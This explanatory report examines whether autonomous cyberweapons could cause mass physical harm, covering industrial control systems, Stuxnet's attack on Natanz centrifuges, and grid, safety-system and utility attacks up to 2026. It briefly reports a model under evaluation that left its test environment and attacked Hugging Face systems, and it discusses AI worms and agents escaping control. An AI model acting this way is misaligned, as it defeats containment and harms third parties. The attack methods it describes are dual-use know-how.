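# How autonomous cyberweapons and malware could cause mass physical harm

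## Control systems, cyberweapons and degrees of autonomy

Small computers run much of the machinery that a modern country depends on. They open valves in waterworks, control turbines, switch high-voltage lines and keep chemical reactors at the right temperature. A cyberweapon is software made or used to damage, disrupt or coerce, rather than only to spy or steal. It is autonomous if, after release, it selects targets or actions without a person approving each one. The question is whether such a weapon could attack these computers and cause deaths or damage on a national scale with nobody directing it.

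Autonomous cyberweapons and malware have not caused mass physical harm so far. McDonnell (2026), in *US grid grows more vulnerable to cyberattacks*, reports that the United States has avoided a large-scale breach of its electricity grid, though a senior energy official told him that the grid's expansion gives adversaries "a growing surface of attack". This record is weak evidence of safety because the technology changes every few months. The alarming things that software can now do are also weak evidence of danger, because much else has to go wrong before a hacked computer leaves a country without water. This section therefore starts with the machinery itself.

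### A pump and its controls

An industrial control system is the set of computers, sensors and networks that run a physical process such as a turbine or a water plant. NIST, the US government's standards institute, describes the usual pattern in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023). A sensor measures a physical property, a controller compares the measurement with a target, and an actuator (such as a valve, breaker or motor) adjusts the process. This loop repeats every few milliseconds in some plants and every few minutes in others.

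Take a pump that fills a town's water tank. A sensor in the tank measures the water level and sends the reading to a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer that switches valves, motors and breakers according to a stored program. The program starts the pump when the level falls below three metres and stops it at five, without human involvement. A remote operator sees the level, the pressure and the state of the pump on a screen, and can change the two limits or stop the pump. Suppose the pump also has a safety instrumented system, as equipment in a refinery or chemical plant often does. This is a separate controller with its own pressure sensor that shuts the pump down when the pressure in the pipe becomes dangerous, whatever the PLC is doing.

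An intruder could falsify information at several points in a control system. If the level reading shows two metres when the tank is full, the PLC follows its program correctly and keeps pumping. If the program or its limits are false, accurate readings lead to bad commands. An intruder could also send false commands from the operator's own workstation, by the same route as legitimate ones, and NIST notes that many older systems lack even password protection. False information on the screen can hide an unauthorised change or alarm operators into taking the wrong action themselves. Interfering with the safety system has no visible effect on an ordinary day, but NIST lists it as a danger to human life because it removes the protection that would have stopped the machine.

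A single false value will often do little damage. If a tank overflows, for example, somebody notices and the operator stops the pump. Serious damage usually takes a combination, such as a harmful command to the machine, a screen that shows normal readings and, in a plant that has one, a safety system that fails to trip. Stuxnet, the malware that damaged centrifuges in Iran, relied on the first two. The separation of the safety system therefore matters. Engineers traditionally kept it physically apart from everything else, but some modern designs let it exchange data with the ordinary controls, which is convenient for plant staff and may give an intruder a path from one to the other.

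### Ways in

An attacker who wants to alter any of those signals remotely needs a way into the network, often through a software flaw. An exploit is a technique or piece of code that uses such a flaw to gain access or control. A zero-day is a flaw for which the maker has not yet issued a fix, so even a careful owner cannot patch it.

Plants can remain vulnerable long after a security update is released. Office staff can simply restart a computer to install one, but a water or chemical plant may run continuously, and NIST says that its owner must test each update thoroughly and plan the outage days or weeks ahead. The equipment commonly stays in service for 10 to 15 years, sometimes on operating systems that the vendor no longer supports. An old, well-documented flaw may therefore be as useful to an attacker as a zero-day.

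Once inside, the malware needs a payload, the part that produces the effect the attacker wants. In ransomware, the payload is the tool that encrypts the victim's files. In an attack on the pump, it would be the code that alters the limits or the program.

A worm is malware that copies itself from machine to machine without a person's help. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) uses the word more broadly to include early email worms, which spread only when somebody opened an attachment. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools so that it can plan and carry out a series of actions. It issues a command, reads the result, and uses that result to generate the next command.

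### Degrees of autonomy

People call very different kinds of software autonomous. The simplest kind follows fixed instructions without supervision. Malware that stops the town's pump at three in the morning can run unattended, but its author chose the pump, the time and the action in advance. Because the software selects nothing after release, it falls outside the definition of an autonomous cyberweapon given above.

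Automatic spread is a real increase in autonomy, because a worm's programmer writes a rule for finding the next machine and cannot know in advance which machines the rule will find. This has been true since the Morris worm of 1988, so a destructive worm can be an autonomous cyberweapon without any AI. Such a worm can also be quite crude. Dubber and Lazar (2025) point out in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* that WannaCry and NotPetya, two worms that spread worldwide in 2017, were only a few hundred kilobytes each and had no adaptive logic. Halstead and Righetti estimate that NotPetya did about $10 billion of damage.

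Software that plans its own actions is more autonomous than worms of that kind, because its author chooses neither the targets nor the method. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a laboratory prototype. According to Forrester's *Autonomous Malware Is No Longer Theoretical*, the prototype ran on open-weight models, which anyone can run on their own machines because the makers publish the parameters, and it could find and exploit flaws as it moved through a network. One expert told Scientific American that older worms could only follow their designer's instructions, whereas this one "can learn". The researchers kept it in an isolated virtual environment. At the end of July 2026, Limacher wrote in *AI Worms* that nobody had yet documented an AI worm outside a laboratory. A year earlier, Dubber and Lazar had likewise found no public evidence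 that any state had deployed a fully autonomous military agent of this type. States do not advertise such deployments, so the lack of public evidence is less conclusive here than it would be in most fields.

A more autonomous cyberweapon is not necessarily more dangerous. A worm with a fixed rule caused what may be the most expensive cyberattack ever, while an agent that plans badly could achieve nothing. Planning helps an attacker when a fixed rule fails. If a machine's owner has repaired the one flaw that a simple worm uses, the worm cannot infect that machine, but an agent can try another flaw. This could matter more for industrial plants than for offices, because plants often run custom software and proprietary protocols, and instructions that stop one town's pump may have no effect on the next town's.

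### Who meant it to happen

Autonomy is a property of the software, separate from whether anyone intended the attack. "Without human direction" can mean at least three things.

A government or group may deliberately release a weapon that is meant to act alone. The prospect of retaliation can still influence that choice, because someone has to make it. Paul Nakasone, a former head of the US National Security Agency and Cyber Command, makes this point in Axios' *The Big One* (2026), saying that states know the United States would answer a direct attack, and not necessarily only in cyberspace.

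Software may also exceed its orders. Here a person starts an operation, or a test, with limits on it, and the software goes past them. ReversingLabs, a software-security company, recounts a case that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, in which a model under evaluation left its test environment and attacked systems belonging to the AI company Hugging Face. Loss of control is the state in which operators can no longer stop or redirect a system that they released or were testing. (Plant engineers use the same phrase when they can no longer command their own machinery. That is a different trouble, although the one could bring on the other.)

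An attack may also start by accident. Nakasone gives the example of a state that has secretly broken into systems that food and water supplies depend on, then loses control of an AI agent, which triggers an outage the state never ordered. The experts Axios consulted tended to think accidental escalation at least as likely as a targeted attack. This is informed opinion, and there is no record of such accidents to check it against. Dubber and Lazar similarly distinguish a deliberate deployment that goes wrong from an agent that escapes its development environment before anyone deploys it.

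The cases overlap. Nakasone's imaginary agent, for example, presumably had some orders, if only to keep its foothold and wait. But the distinction is useful because the remedies differ. The threat of retaliation may deter a government from deliberately releasing a weapon, but it does not prevent faults in software that the government believes is under control. Careful testing and containment help with those faults but do not stop a deliberate release.

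### What counts as a catastrophe

Dubber and Lazar take their definition of catastrophic risk from Richard Posner, an American judge and legal scholar, who wrote in 2008 of "events of low or unknown probability that if they occur inflict enormous losses". He added that a large part of these losses is often not monetary. Posner placed the Indian Ocean tsunami of 2004 near the lower end of such events, with pandemics and large asteroid strikes further up. The definition sets no numerical threshold for losses, so two analysts could disagree about whether the same blackout qualifies.

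Writers on AI policy mostly measure harm in money instead, and they have not settled on an amount. Halstead and Righetti note that California's AI safety law, SB 53, sets its threshold at $1 billion of economic harm, while OpenAI tracks capabilities that could cause more than $100 billion. *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, a July 2026 study by Matthew van der Merwe of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), mainly uses the $100 billion figure and treats $10 billion as a lower threshold that attackers could reach much more easily.

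According to the study, an attack on the US grid would have to leave around 100 million people without power for roughly a week to reach the higher figure of $100 billion in damage. That is about 700 million person-days of outage, counting one person without power for one day as one person-day. GovAI puts this four orders of magnitude above any cyberattack on a grid to date, which implies that the worst so far caused roughly 70,000 person-days of outage.

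Halstead and Righetti estimate that NotPetya has already reached the $10 billion mark, but few people would put it in the same class as the tsunami. Their estimate covers only economic damage, and their risk model leaves out attacks that cause physical damage, so the model cannot be used to estimate how many people a worm in a waterworks might kill. $10 billion can reasonably be read as the mark of a very severe attack of a kind the world has already seen. "Catastrophe" is better reserved for damage of around $100 billion, or for deaths on the scale of a major natural disaster even if the economic damage is smaller.

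### From one pump to a catastrophe

For tampering with a pump to grow into harm of that size, several conditions have to hold together.

The attacker's software needs access to the controllers, which used to be hard to get because control systems were isolated from other networks and ran on specialised hardware. According to NIST, they gradually lost that isolation as plants adopted ordinary computers, standard network protocols and connections to the corporate office.

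After gaining access, an intruder still has to produce a physical effect. Reading the tank's level does no harm by itself, and stopping the pump causes only an interruption. To break the pump or send unsafe water to the town, the intruder must also get past any safety system and the people watching the screen.

Mass physical harm requires scale, which an attacker can reach in two ways. One is to strike many sites at once. GovAI concludes that the main constraint on a $100 billion grid attack is the capacity to coordinate different skills against dozens to hundreds of targets, more than any single technical feat. The other is to start a cascading failure, in which the loss of one component overloads others until they fail too. In an example from NIST, a disrupted microwave link leaves grid operators unable to monitor or command their equipment. A large generating unit goes offline, a substation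 loses power, and the resulting imbalance blacks out a wide area, including the refineries, pipelines and water-treatment works that depend on the grid.

Persistence also matters, because an hour-long blackout is only an inconvenience to most people. Johansmeyer (2025) compared several blackouts to see whether they led to civil unrest, and observes that the damage from cyberattacks is often reversible. Engineers can reload a PLC's program from a backup, but they have to repair or replace a burnt-out motor, so attacks that destroy equipment belong in a different category from attacks that only switch it off. Malware that returns after each clean-up could also prolong an outage without breaking anything.

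The last condition is that operators cannot recover by other means. NIST advises operators to design plants that can step down from full automation to an emergency mode with more human involvement, and from there to manual operation. A town whose staff can run the pump by hand may get through a long computer outage with little harm. Dubber and Lazar say that existing infrastructure often lacks such fallbacks because they cost money and owners trust their outer defences.

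In principle, the chance of a catastrophe is the chance of access, multiplied by the chance of a physical effect given access, and so on through the remaining steps. If each of the five steps had a 50 percent chance of succeeding once the earlier ones had, the whole sequence would succeed about 3 percent of the time. These odds are only an illustration, and the real ones change as an attack proceeds. For example, repair crews who could restore one town's pump in an afternoon need fuel, telephones and spare parts, and a regional blackout can cut off all three at once.

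## How Stuxnet damaged centrifuges

Stuxnet is the best-documented case of software wrecking industrial machinery. It targeted the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in Iran, and most public knowledge of it comes from people who analyzed its code after its discovery in 2010. The *Stuxnet Dossier*, by three researchers at the US antivirus company Symantec, is the standard account of how it spread. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013), by Ralph Langner, a German specialist in the security of industrial controllers, explains what it was meant to do to the plant. These analyses give a detailed picture of the attackers' intentions, but the amount of damage Stuxnet did is much less certain.

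### The plant

A gas centrifuge is a thin-walled rotor that spins uranium hexafluoride gas at very high speed. The heavier molecules move towards the wall, which leaves the gas near the middle slightly richer in the isotope that reactors and bombs need. One centrifuge enriches the gas very little, so a plant pipes many together into a cascade. At Natanz a cascade had 164 centrifuges in 15 stages. Fresh gas entered at the tenth stage. Enriched gas left at one end of the cascade and depleted gas at the other.

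Iran's standard centrifuge, the IR-1, was an obsolete European design that broke often. According to Langner, Iran tolerated this because it could build centrifuges faster than they failed. It also built an unusual protection system to keep the cascades running. When a centrifuge began to vibrate, its three fast shut-off valves cut it off from its neighbours, and staff replaced it. If too many centrifuges in a stage dropped out, the gas pressure rose, and another valve let the excess escape. Extra gas puts more load on the spinning rotor, and at high enough pressure the gas turns solid.

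Siemens controllers operated these valves, and a separate group of smaller Siemens controllers set the rotors' speed. The first known version of Stuxnet attacked the valve controllers, and later versions attacked the speed controllers.

### Crossing the gap

The control systems at Natanz had no internet connection (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010, *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*). But engineers program controllers from ordinary Windows computers running Siemens software called Step 7, and they carry those computers, and the USB sticks they plug into them, from place to place.

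The early version depended entirely on this traffic because it spread only through infected Step 7 project files, where engineers keep a controller's program. *Stuxnet 0.5*, a later Symantec analysis by McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues, found that somebody had submitted a copy to a public malware-scanning service in November 2007, but it attracted no attention. Two years before that, the attackers had registered the servers it reported to.

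From June 2009 the attackers released versions that copied themselves across local networks and through USB sticks. These carried exploits for four Windows zero-days, and some carried stolen digital certificates that made the malware look like legitimate driver software. Langner suspects that the attackers had lost their direct route to the plant's engineers, or that outside firms had installed the speed controls. Symantec traced about 12,000 infections back to ten original ones, at five organisations with a presence in Iran. According to Langner, contractors then unknowingly carried the malware into the plant, because their own security was worse than the plant's and they had good reason to connect their laptops to its most sensitive equipment.

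The attackers used the controllers' ordinary functions, much as an engineer would when loading a new program, so they did not need a zero-day for the controllers themselves. Langner considers this more worrying than a software bug, because a vendor can patch a bug quickly but may leave a feature in place for years.

### Recognising the target

Once the early version reached a computer with Step 7, it checked whether it had found the right plant. It read the labels engineers had given to valves and sensors and compared them with a pattern stored in the code. The pattern included the number of stages, the number of centrifuges in each stage and a set of module names, some of which were publicly known to be used at Natanz. The code then scored up to 18 cascades against this pattern and prepared to attack the six that matched best.

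McDonald and colleagues found that, before attacking, Stuxnet monitored the valves and pressures until enrichment had settled into a steady state, which could take about 30 days.

Later versions instead checked for frequency converters, a kind of programmable power supply that sets the speed of a centrifuge motor. The code counted the converters from two manufacturers, one Finnish and one Iranian, and did not alter the controller if it found too few. These checks are the main reason the worm did so little damage even though it reached many computers.

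### The attack on pressure

The code began the attack by recording 21 seconds of readings from the plant's sensors, which it then played back in a loop until the attack ended. The recorded readings went to the operators' screens and to the legitimate control program, which kept running on false information while its commands no longer reached the valves. Langner published this finding in November 2010 and notes that Symantec's researchers confirmed it the following February (Langner, 2011).

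While the recording played, the code shut the valves at both ends of the cascade and on many of the centrifuges in between. Gas kept flowing in but could not get out. The escape valves should have opened as the pressure rose, but Langner believes, with some uncertainty, that the code had altered the calibration of the pressure sensors so that dangerous pressure registered as normal.

Stuxnet used the equipment meant to protect the centrifuges to damage them. That equipment protected only machinery, so it was not a full safety instrumented system, which also protects people. Years later, attackers reached a system of that kind with Triton, malware found at a Saudi petrochemical plant.

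Analysts differ over how much destruction the attackers wanted. McDonald and colleagues note that the code allowed pressure to reach five times its normal level, enough to cause serious damage and perhaps to solidify the gas. Langner gives more weight to the fact that the code monitored the centrifuges closely and stopped the attack. Letting the gas solidify would have destroyed hundreds of machines at once, and Iranian engineers would soon have found out why. He concludes that the attackers more likely meant to strain the rotors so that they broke early, though not necessarily during the attack. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013) likewise suggests that striking a third of a module's cascades could have damaged many centrifuges without making the operator suspicious. This explanation seems better, because attackers who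 wanted a spectacular failure would probably not have worked so hard to end the attack in time.

Nobody outside the operation knows whether the pressure attack worked. The attackers later replaced it, which suggests it had not done everything they wanted.

### The attack on speed

The second method was much simpler. An IR-1 rotor normally turns at about 63,000 revolutions per minute. Stuxnet commanded the motors to speed up to 84,600 for 15 minutes, then returned control to the legitimate program. About a month later it commanded them to slow almost to a standstill and speed up again, which took 50 minutes. After another month the cycle started again.

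Both speeding up and slowing down could break a rotor. Albright and colleagues calculate that at the top speed, the wall of the aluminium rotor would be moving at 443 metres per second, close to the most the metal can bear. Slowing down is dangerous because the rotor's working speed lies above certain critical speeds at which it shakes, and it may break each time it passes through one.

The motors probably could not fully reach the speeds these commands set. Albright and colleagues calculate that 15 minutes of acceleration would have brought the rotors to between 79,000 and 83,000 revolutions per minute, and that in the slow phase the rotors may have lost less than a fifth of their speed before the attack ended. These smaller changes could still have destroyed the rotors, but they make the outcome of any one attack hard to predict.

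The speed attack suspended the legitimate control program, including the part that updated the rotor speed in the controller's memory, so any screen that displayed the speed went on showing the last value from before the attack. The frozen number looked healthy because rotor speed is supposed to stay constant. Many accounts say that operators saw recorded readings during this attack too, which Langner calls the most common technical mistake about Stuxnet. He thinks experienced staff could have heard 164 centrifuges slowing down together if they had taken off their ear protectors in the hall.

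The attackers also left the protection system working this time, although they already had the code to disable it. The system could still isolate broken centrifuges and empty the cascade of gas in an emergency.

### Why it counts as autonomous

Stuxnet was an autonomous cyberweapon, though it contained nothing that people would now call AI. Infected computers could fetch new code from the attackers' servers, but the attackers could not count on computers inside the plant reaching those servers. So, according to Symantec, they built everything needed for the sabotage into the program itself. McDonald and colleagues describe the early version as "designed to be autonomous". A newer copy could still get in on a USB stick and pass from one infected machine to the next, but no one outside the plant could watch the pressure and choose when to start the sabotage.

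The attackers chose Natanz and the two ways of breaking a rotor. After release, the software selected the cascades, determined when the plant was ready, picked which centrifuges to shut off (partly at random) and determined when to stop. It had more autonomy than a program that switches off a pump at a fixed hour, but far less than an AI agent, because every choice followed a rule that a programmer had written for that one plant.

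The attackers had written the decision to attack into the code, and Langner found no function that would have let them disable Stuxnet on a controller it had already infected. The early version stopped infecting new computers on 4 July 2009, and later versions were set to stop on 24 June 2012, but neither date ended attacks on infected controllers. In August 2010 Iran's telecommunications provider blocked Stuxnet's command servers, and the attackers lost what influence they still had. From then on, only staff at the plant could have removed the code, by reloading the controllers from a clean computer. Strictly speaking, this was a loss of control, though one the attackers had accepted in advance. It did little harm because the code attacked only systems that met a narrow set of conditions.

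### What it achieved

In late 2009 or early 2010, Iran removed and replaced about 1,000 centrifuges at Natanz, according to Albright and colleagues, who rely on quarterly reports by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In one module, Iran had disconnected 11 of the 18 cascades by February 2010. *Iran's Natanz nuclear facility recovered quickly from Stuxnet cyberattack* (Warrick, 2011) reports that IAEA inspectors' cameras filmed workers carrying out crate after crate of broken equipment.

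Some of those centrifuges would have broken anyway. Officials close to the IAEA put the normal failure rate at up to 10 percent a year, and the plant had 8,692 centrifuges at its peak, so Iran could have expected to lose as many as 870 a year. Losing 1,000 in three to six months is roughly two to five times that rate, though sabotage is not the only possible explanation.

Albright and colleagues doubt that the failures came from a faulty batch of centrifuges, because the machines in the worst-hit module had run well for months beforehand. They also found a strong link between Stuxnet and the IR-1 centrifuge. The code returns the motors to 1,064 hertz (cycles per second), exactly the figure that an official from a government tracking the programme had given them for the IR-1 in 2008, well before Stuxnet was publicly known. However, they could not confirm that Natanz used the frequency converters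 that the code checks for. Langner adds that no one knows how many controllers Stuxnet infected and that the plant's troubles in 2009 could in theory have had another cause. Iran's president at the time, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, admitted that hostile software had caused problems for "a limited number of our centrifuges", without naming Stuxnet. Overall, Stuxnet probably broke a substantial share of the 1,000 centrifuges, but the exact number is unknown.

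The effect on Iran's nuclear programme is even harder to measure. Output of enriched uranium rose in the months when the centrifuges were failing, but stayed well below what the machines should have produced. Langner puts the delay at about two years, but this is one analyst's estimate and depends on a guess about what Iran would have produced without Stuxnet. By the summer of 2010 Iran was running about 4,000 centrifuges and had another 5,000 in storage, so it could replace its losses quickly.

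Stuxnet spread far beyond the plant. By the end of September 2010 Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers in more than 155 countries, some 60 percent of them in Iran. Langner thinks contractors carried the worm to their other customers, and that it spread from there through private connections between companies. He rejects the popular story that a programming error let it escape when an engineer connected his laptop to an infected controller and later to the internet. An infected controller, he says, held only the payload and not the part that spreads. Symantec's researchers call these extra infections collateral damage, but most owners only had to clean a computer. Siemens said that none of its customers had suffered harm to their plants.

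### Who made it

No government has openly admitted responsibility. The code shows what the target was and that the attackers knew a great deal about it, but not who they were.

The usual attribution of Stuxnet to the United States and Israel comes from journalism. In June 2012 David Sanger of the *New York Times*, relying on unnamed officials, described a joint sabotage campaign called Operation Olympic Games that began under President George W. Bush and continued under President Obama. Dutch press reports in 2024 added that an engineer working for Dutch intelligence had carried infected equipment into the plant. Langner also suspects American agencies, largely because they were already sabotaging nuclear programmes. The attribution is widely accepted and fits the technical evidence, but it still rests on reporting and inference.

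### Proof of concept or expensive exception

Before Stuxnet, people had already shown under controlled conditions that commands can destroy machinery, as Segal observes in *Cyber Conflict After Stuxnet*. The best-known example is the 2007 Aurora test at the Idaho National Laboratory in the United States. Researchers sent commands that disconnected a large diesel generator from the power grid and reconnected it when the two were out of step, and the resulting jolts wrecked the generator. The test showed that commands can destroy this type of equipment, but it left out most of what makes a real attack difficult, since the researchers owned the machine, knew it well and had nobody trying to stop them.

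Langner argues that although Stuxnet was designed specifically for Natanz, others could learn from its methods how to take over a controller, deceive its operators and look for the weak point in a physical process. He accepts that Stuxnet needed the resources of a state, above all for testing, which must have involved a working cascade filled with real uranium hexafluoride. Later attackers would choose easier targets. Power stations, substations and chemical plants use standard equipment from a few suppliers, and much of it is easier to reach than an underground enrichment hall.

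The political scientist Jon Lindsay draws nearly the opposite lesson in *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013). He argues that turning code into a weapon is complicated enough to make attack harder, and defence more practical, than people tend to assume. In his view, cyberweapons slightly increase the power of states that are already strong, but technical and human uncertainties limit their revolutionary potential. He also thinks that such weapons appeal most when deterrence is working, which fits Stuxnet, a campaign of covert sabotage between countries that did not want a war.

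The known effort behind Stuxnet supports him. Symantec estimated that it took five to ten core developers six months, though it called this speculation. The estimate excludes managers, quality testers and the years of intelligence gathering on the plant. The attack broke perhaps 1,000 centrifuges, which Iran replaced from stock. If such a narrow effect at one plant takes this much work, causing a national catastrophe by the same method looks far out of reach.

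But much of the expense went toward secrecy. The attackers wanted Iranian engineers to keep blaming their own centrifuges for months, and an attacker who does not mind discovery can skip much of that work. Langner remarks that the attackers only had to wait for the pressure attack to cause catastrophic destruction. An attacker may also not need to break anything, since hackers caused blackouts in Ukraine in 2015 and 2016 without doing so. Lindsay's argument is therefore strongest for precise, hidden damage to a well-guarded site and weaker for crude attacks on ordinary sites.

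Standard equipment makes the second and third targets easier to attack, but each still takes work. Symantec points out that each controller has its own configuration, so the attackers would first have needed the plant's design documents. Most of Stuxnet's expense came from this kind of knowledge and the engineering skill to use it. In 2013 Langner expected that the engineering method could be taught and ultimately "implemented in algorithms". Software that applied the method would remove part of the expense on which Lindsay's argument depends, but attackers would still have to obtain the plant's plans and find some way to test the weapon before using it.

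## Attacks on power grids, safety systems and utilities since 2015

Since Stuxnet, most attackers have chosen easier targets, such as regional power companies, heating networks, waterworks and, in 2026, supermarket freezers, and they have seldom tried to hide the results. The table compares the main publicly known cases. It omits attacks that reached only office computers, such as the 2021 ransomware attack that led the American company Colonial Pipeline to shut down its fuel pipeline as a precaution.

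| Date and place | System reached | Physical effect | People affected | Duration | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2015, Ukraine | Control rooms of three regional power companies | Blackout | About 225,000 customers | One to six hours | Crews closed the breakers by hand |
| December 2016, Kyiv | One transmission substation | Blackout in part of the city | No count of people; about a fifth of the city's demand at that hour | About an hour | Staff switched the substation back on by hand |
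| June and August 2017, Saudi Arabia | Safety controllers at a petrochemical plant | Two emergency shutdowns | No injuries | Temporary | Investigators found the malware after the second shutdown |
| January 2024, Lviv | Controllers in the district heating network | Loss of heat in freezing weather | Residents of more than 600 apartment buildings | Almost two days | Staff restored the controllers |
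| December 2025, Poland | More than 30 wind and solar farms; a heat and power plant | Some control equipment ruined, but power and heat kept flowing | Nobody lost supply; the heat plant serves nearly 500,000 | No outage | Security software stopped the attack on the heat plant |
| July 2026, United States | Controllers at water utilities in at least 12 states | Pressure loss and some flooding | Parts of a county utility with 300,000 customers, among others | Mostly hours | Staff took controllers offline and ran equipment by hand |
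| Summer 2026, United Kingdom | A power plant, according to one newspaper | Plant shutdown | No effect on the wider supply | Four days | Not public |
| October 2026, France | Refrigeration controllers at hundreds of supermarkets | Spoiled food, some fires and floods | Staff and customers of those stores | One night, with a longer clean-up | Technicians restored each store in turn |
| November 2026, at least eight European countries | Refrigeration controllers at dozens of stores | Spoiled food | Staff and customers of those stores | One night | Technicians disconnected the units from the network |

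The true number of attacks is probably higher. No federal rule requires American water utilities to report a hack, according to CBS News' *America's water systems are getting hacked amid security gaps*, and few companies disclose one voluntarily.

### Ukraine, 2015: people at the controls

On the afternoon of 23 December 2015, operators at a power company in western Ukraine watched a cursor move across a control screen on its own and open one circuit breaker after another. They could not regain control of it.

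The intruders had begun months earlier by emailing infected documents to employees. The malware in the documents, called BlackEnergy, gave them access to office computers at three regional power companies. They collected staff passwords there and used them to enter the control networks through employees' remote connections. American investigators who later visited Ukraine reported that the attacks on the three companies began within 30 minutes of each other and that about 225,000 customers lost power.

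The intruders also tried to slow the repairs. They overwrote the software in devices that carry commands to the substations, so operators could no longer close the breakers remotely. They erased control-room computers, interfered with backup power and flooded a call centre with calls so that customers could not report the outage.

Crews could still drive to the substations and close the breakers by hand, and power returned in one to six hours. The damage to the control systems lasted much longer, and two months later the companies still had only limited remote control.

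If all 225,000 customers had lost power for the full six hours, the total would be about 56,000 customer-days. The number of person-days is uncertain because a customer is often a household of several people and many had power back sooner. But the estimate is close to the roughly 70,000 person-days that GovAI's comparison implies for the worst attack on a grid.

Intruders chose which breakers to open and clicked on them. The BlackEnergy malware operated none itself, so the attack was not autonomous in the sense used here. Relying on people also limited the attack's size, because each company needed intruders who had studied its control screens. Striking 30 companies at once would have taken many more intruders.

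### Ukraine, 2016: software that opened breakers

A year later, the attackers had software that could issue the commands they had previously clicked by hand. Shortly before midnight on 17 December 2016, a transmission substation north of Kyiv lost power, and the city lost about a fifth of the electricity it was using at the time. ESET, a Slovak security company, published an analysis of the malware in June 2017 and named it Industroyer.

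Industroyer could send commands directly to a substation's equipment in four of the standard protocols that grid operators use. It could do this without exploiting a flaw because the protocols date from a time when engineers assumed that anyone on the network belonged there. The attackers set a start time, and the software then sent the commands to open the breakers without further human input.

Some of Industroyer's modules could only command equipment on a list the attackers had prepared. Another module could search the local network for equipment to command, which meets the definition of an autonomous cyberweapon, though only within one substation. Industroyer did not spread by itself; people had to break into the network and install it.

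The automated attack caused a shorter blackout than the manual one. It affected one site instead of dozens, and staff restored power by hand in about an hour. The malware also included a tool for disabling protective relays, which disconnect a line when the current becomes dangerous. In 2019 Joe Slowik of Dragos, an American industrial security company, argued that the attackers wanted staff to switch the lines back on without this protection, which could have wrecked equipment and caused a far longer outage. A programming mistake sent the tool's messages to the wrong addresses, so the relays kept working.

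Slowik inferred this plan from the code, and nobody can confirm it. If he is right, manual repair, which had quickly ended the 2015 blackout, could have caused the most damage in the 2016 attack.

In 2020 the United States charged six officers of Russian military intelligence over operations that included both blackouts. The same unit, often called Sandworm, tried a new version of Industroyer on a Ukrainian energy company in April 2022, but defenders found it in time. According to the security company Mandiant, the unit cut power in part of Ukraine that October by misusing a substation's own control software. The outage coincided with missile strikes on the country's infrastructure, so the harm from the cyberattack is hard to separate from the harm done by the missiles.

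### Triton and the last line of defence

The blackouts in Ukraine were disruptive, but electricity companies expect breakers to open and know how to close them. Engineers worried more about Triton, even though it caused no reported lasting damage.

In 2017 intruders reached the safety instrumented system of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia, which used Schneider Electric's Triconex controllers. If the controllers had failed to shut down the plant in an emergency, there could have been an explosion or a release of toxic hydrogen sulphide gas.

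Each controller has a physical key switch that should block reprogramming during normal operation, but staff had left several keys in the position that allows changes. The intruders had already reached a computer connected to the controllers, so they could load their own code. They also used a zero-day to install a backdoor.

The plant shut down in June 2017, and staff blamed a mechanical fault in the safety system. It shut down again in August, and this time an investigation found the malware. FireEye, an American security company, traced the shutdown to a routine check that compares the code on a controller's duplicate processors. The code did not match, so the controller stopped the plant, as designed.

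FireEye thought the attackers had caused the shutdown by accident. Anyone who only wanted to stop the plant had easier ways to do it, and the effort the attackers put into the safety controllers suggests a more dangerous aim. This inference is reasonable, but investigators have not published any code that would have pushed the plant into danger. In October 2020 the US Treasury sanctioned a Russian state research institute, saying it had built the tools.

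The case alarmed engineers, although it caused no casualties, because they calculate a plant's risks by assuming that its ordinary controls and safety system fail independently. As an illustration, if the ordinary controls let the process become dangerous once every ten years, and the safety system fails to respond one time in a thousand, a serious accident would happen about once in 10,000 years. An intruder who disables the safety system unnoticed raises the rate to once in ten years, and one who also commands the ordinary controls can choose when the accident happens. If the code had worked properly, the plant would have kept running without its safety system, and staff would have had no reason to check it.

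### Heat in Lviv and wind farms in Poland

The attack on Lviv's heating network in January 2024 used much simpler methods. Dragos, which found the malware and named it FrostyGoop, described it as a program that sends commands over Modbus, a protocol that many makes of industrial controller use. An operator has to supply the targets and the commands. In Lviv, false commands made heating controllers record wrong measurements and malfunction. The intruders had also installed older controller software that hid the readings from staff. More than 600 apartment buildings had no heat for almost two days in below-freezing temperatures.

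This little-known attack may have caused more disruption than the 2015 blackout. If each building housed an average of 150 people, about 90,000 people lost heat, for a total of roughly 180,000 person-days. The figure of 150 is a guess, but even half that would put the total above the estimate for the blackout.

On 29 December 2025, attackers struck more than 30 Polish wind and solar farms and a plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. They damaged the equipment that connects each farm to the grid operator, in some cases beyond repair. The operator could no longer monitor the farms remotely, but the turbines and panels kept generating power. At the heat plant, security software blocked malware meant to erase the computers. Polish investigators and private analysts both thought the attackers were probably Russian, but disagreed about which group was responsible.

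The attack reached 30 wind farms in Poland but had little effect. Wind farms keep running when operators lose contact with them, and even if all 30 had stopped, that would not have been enough to unbalance the country's grid. However, replacing ruined controllers at dozens of rural sites takes far longer than reclosing an opened breaker.

### The 2026 campaign against American controllers

In the United States, the main targets have been PLCs connected directly to the internet. During a campaign that began in November 2023, a group linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guard compromised at least 75 devices. One controlled a station that pumps water to two townships near Aliquippa, Pennsylvania. Hammer recounts in *The Password Was Still the Factory Default* that the staff took the device offline and ran the station by hand.

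A second campaign began after war broke out between Iran and the United States and Israel in early 2026. The FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), a warning from seven US agencies, describes attacks since at least March on local government, water and energy sites. The intruders used the manufacturers' programming software to connect to poorly configured PLCs, copied the stored programs, and changed or deleted parts of them. They also falsified what operators saw on their screens. A few victims suffered disruption and financial losses.

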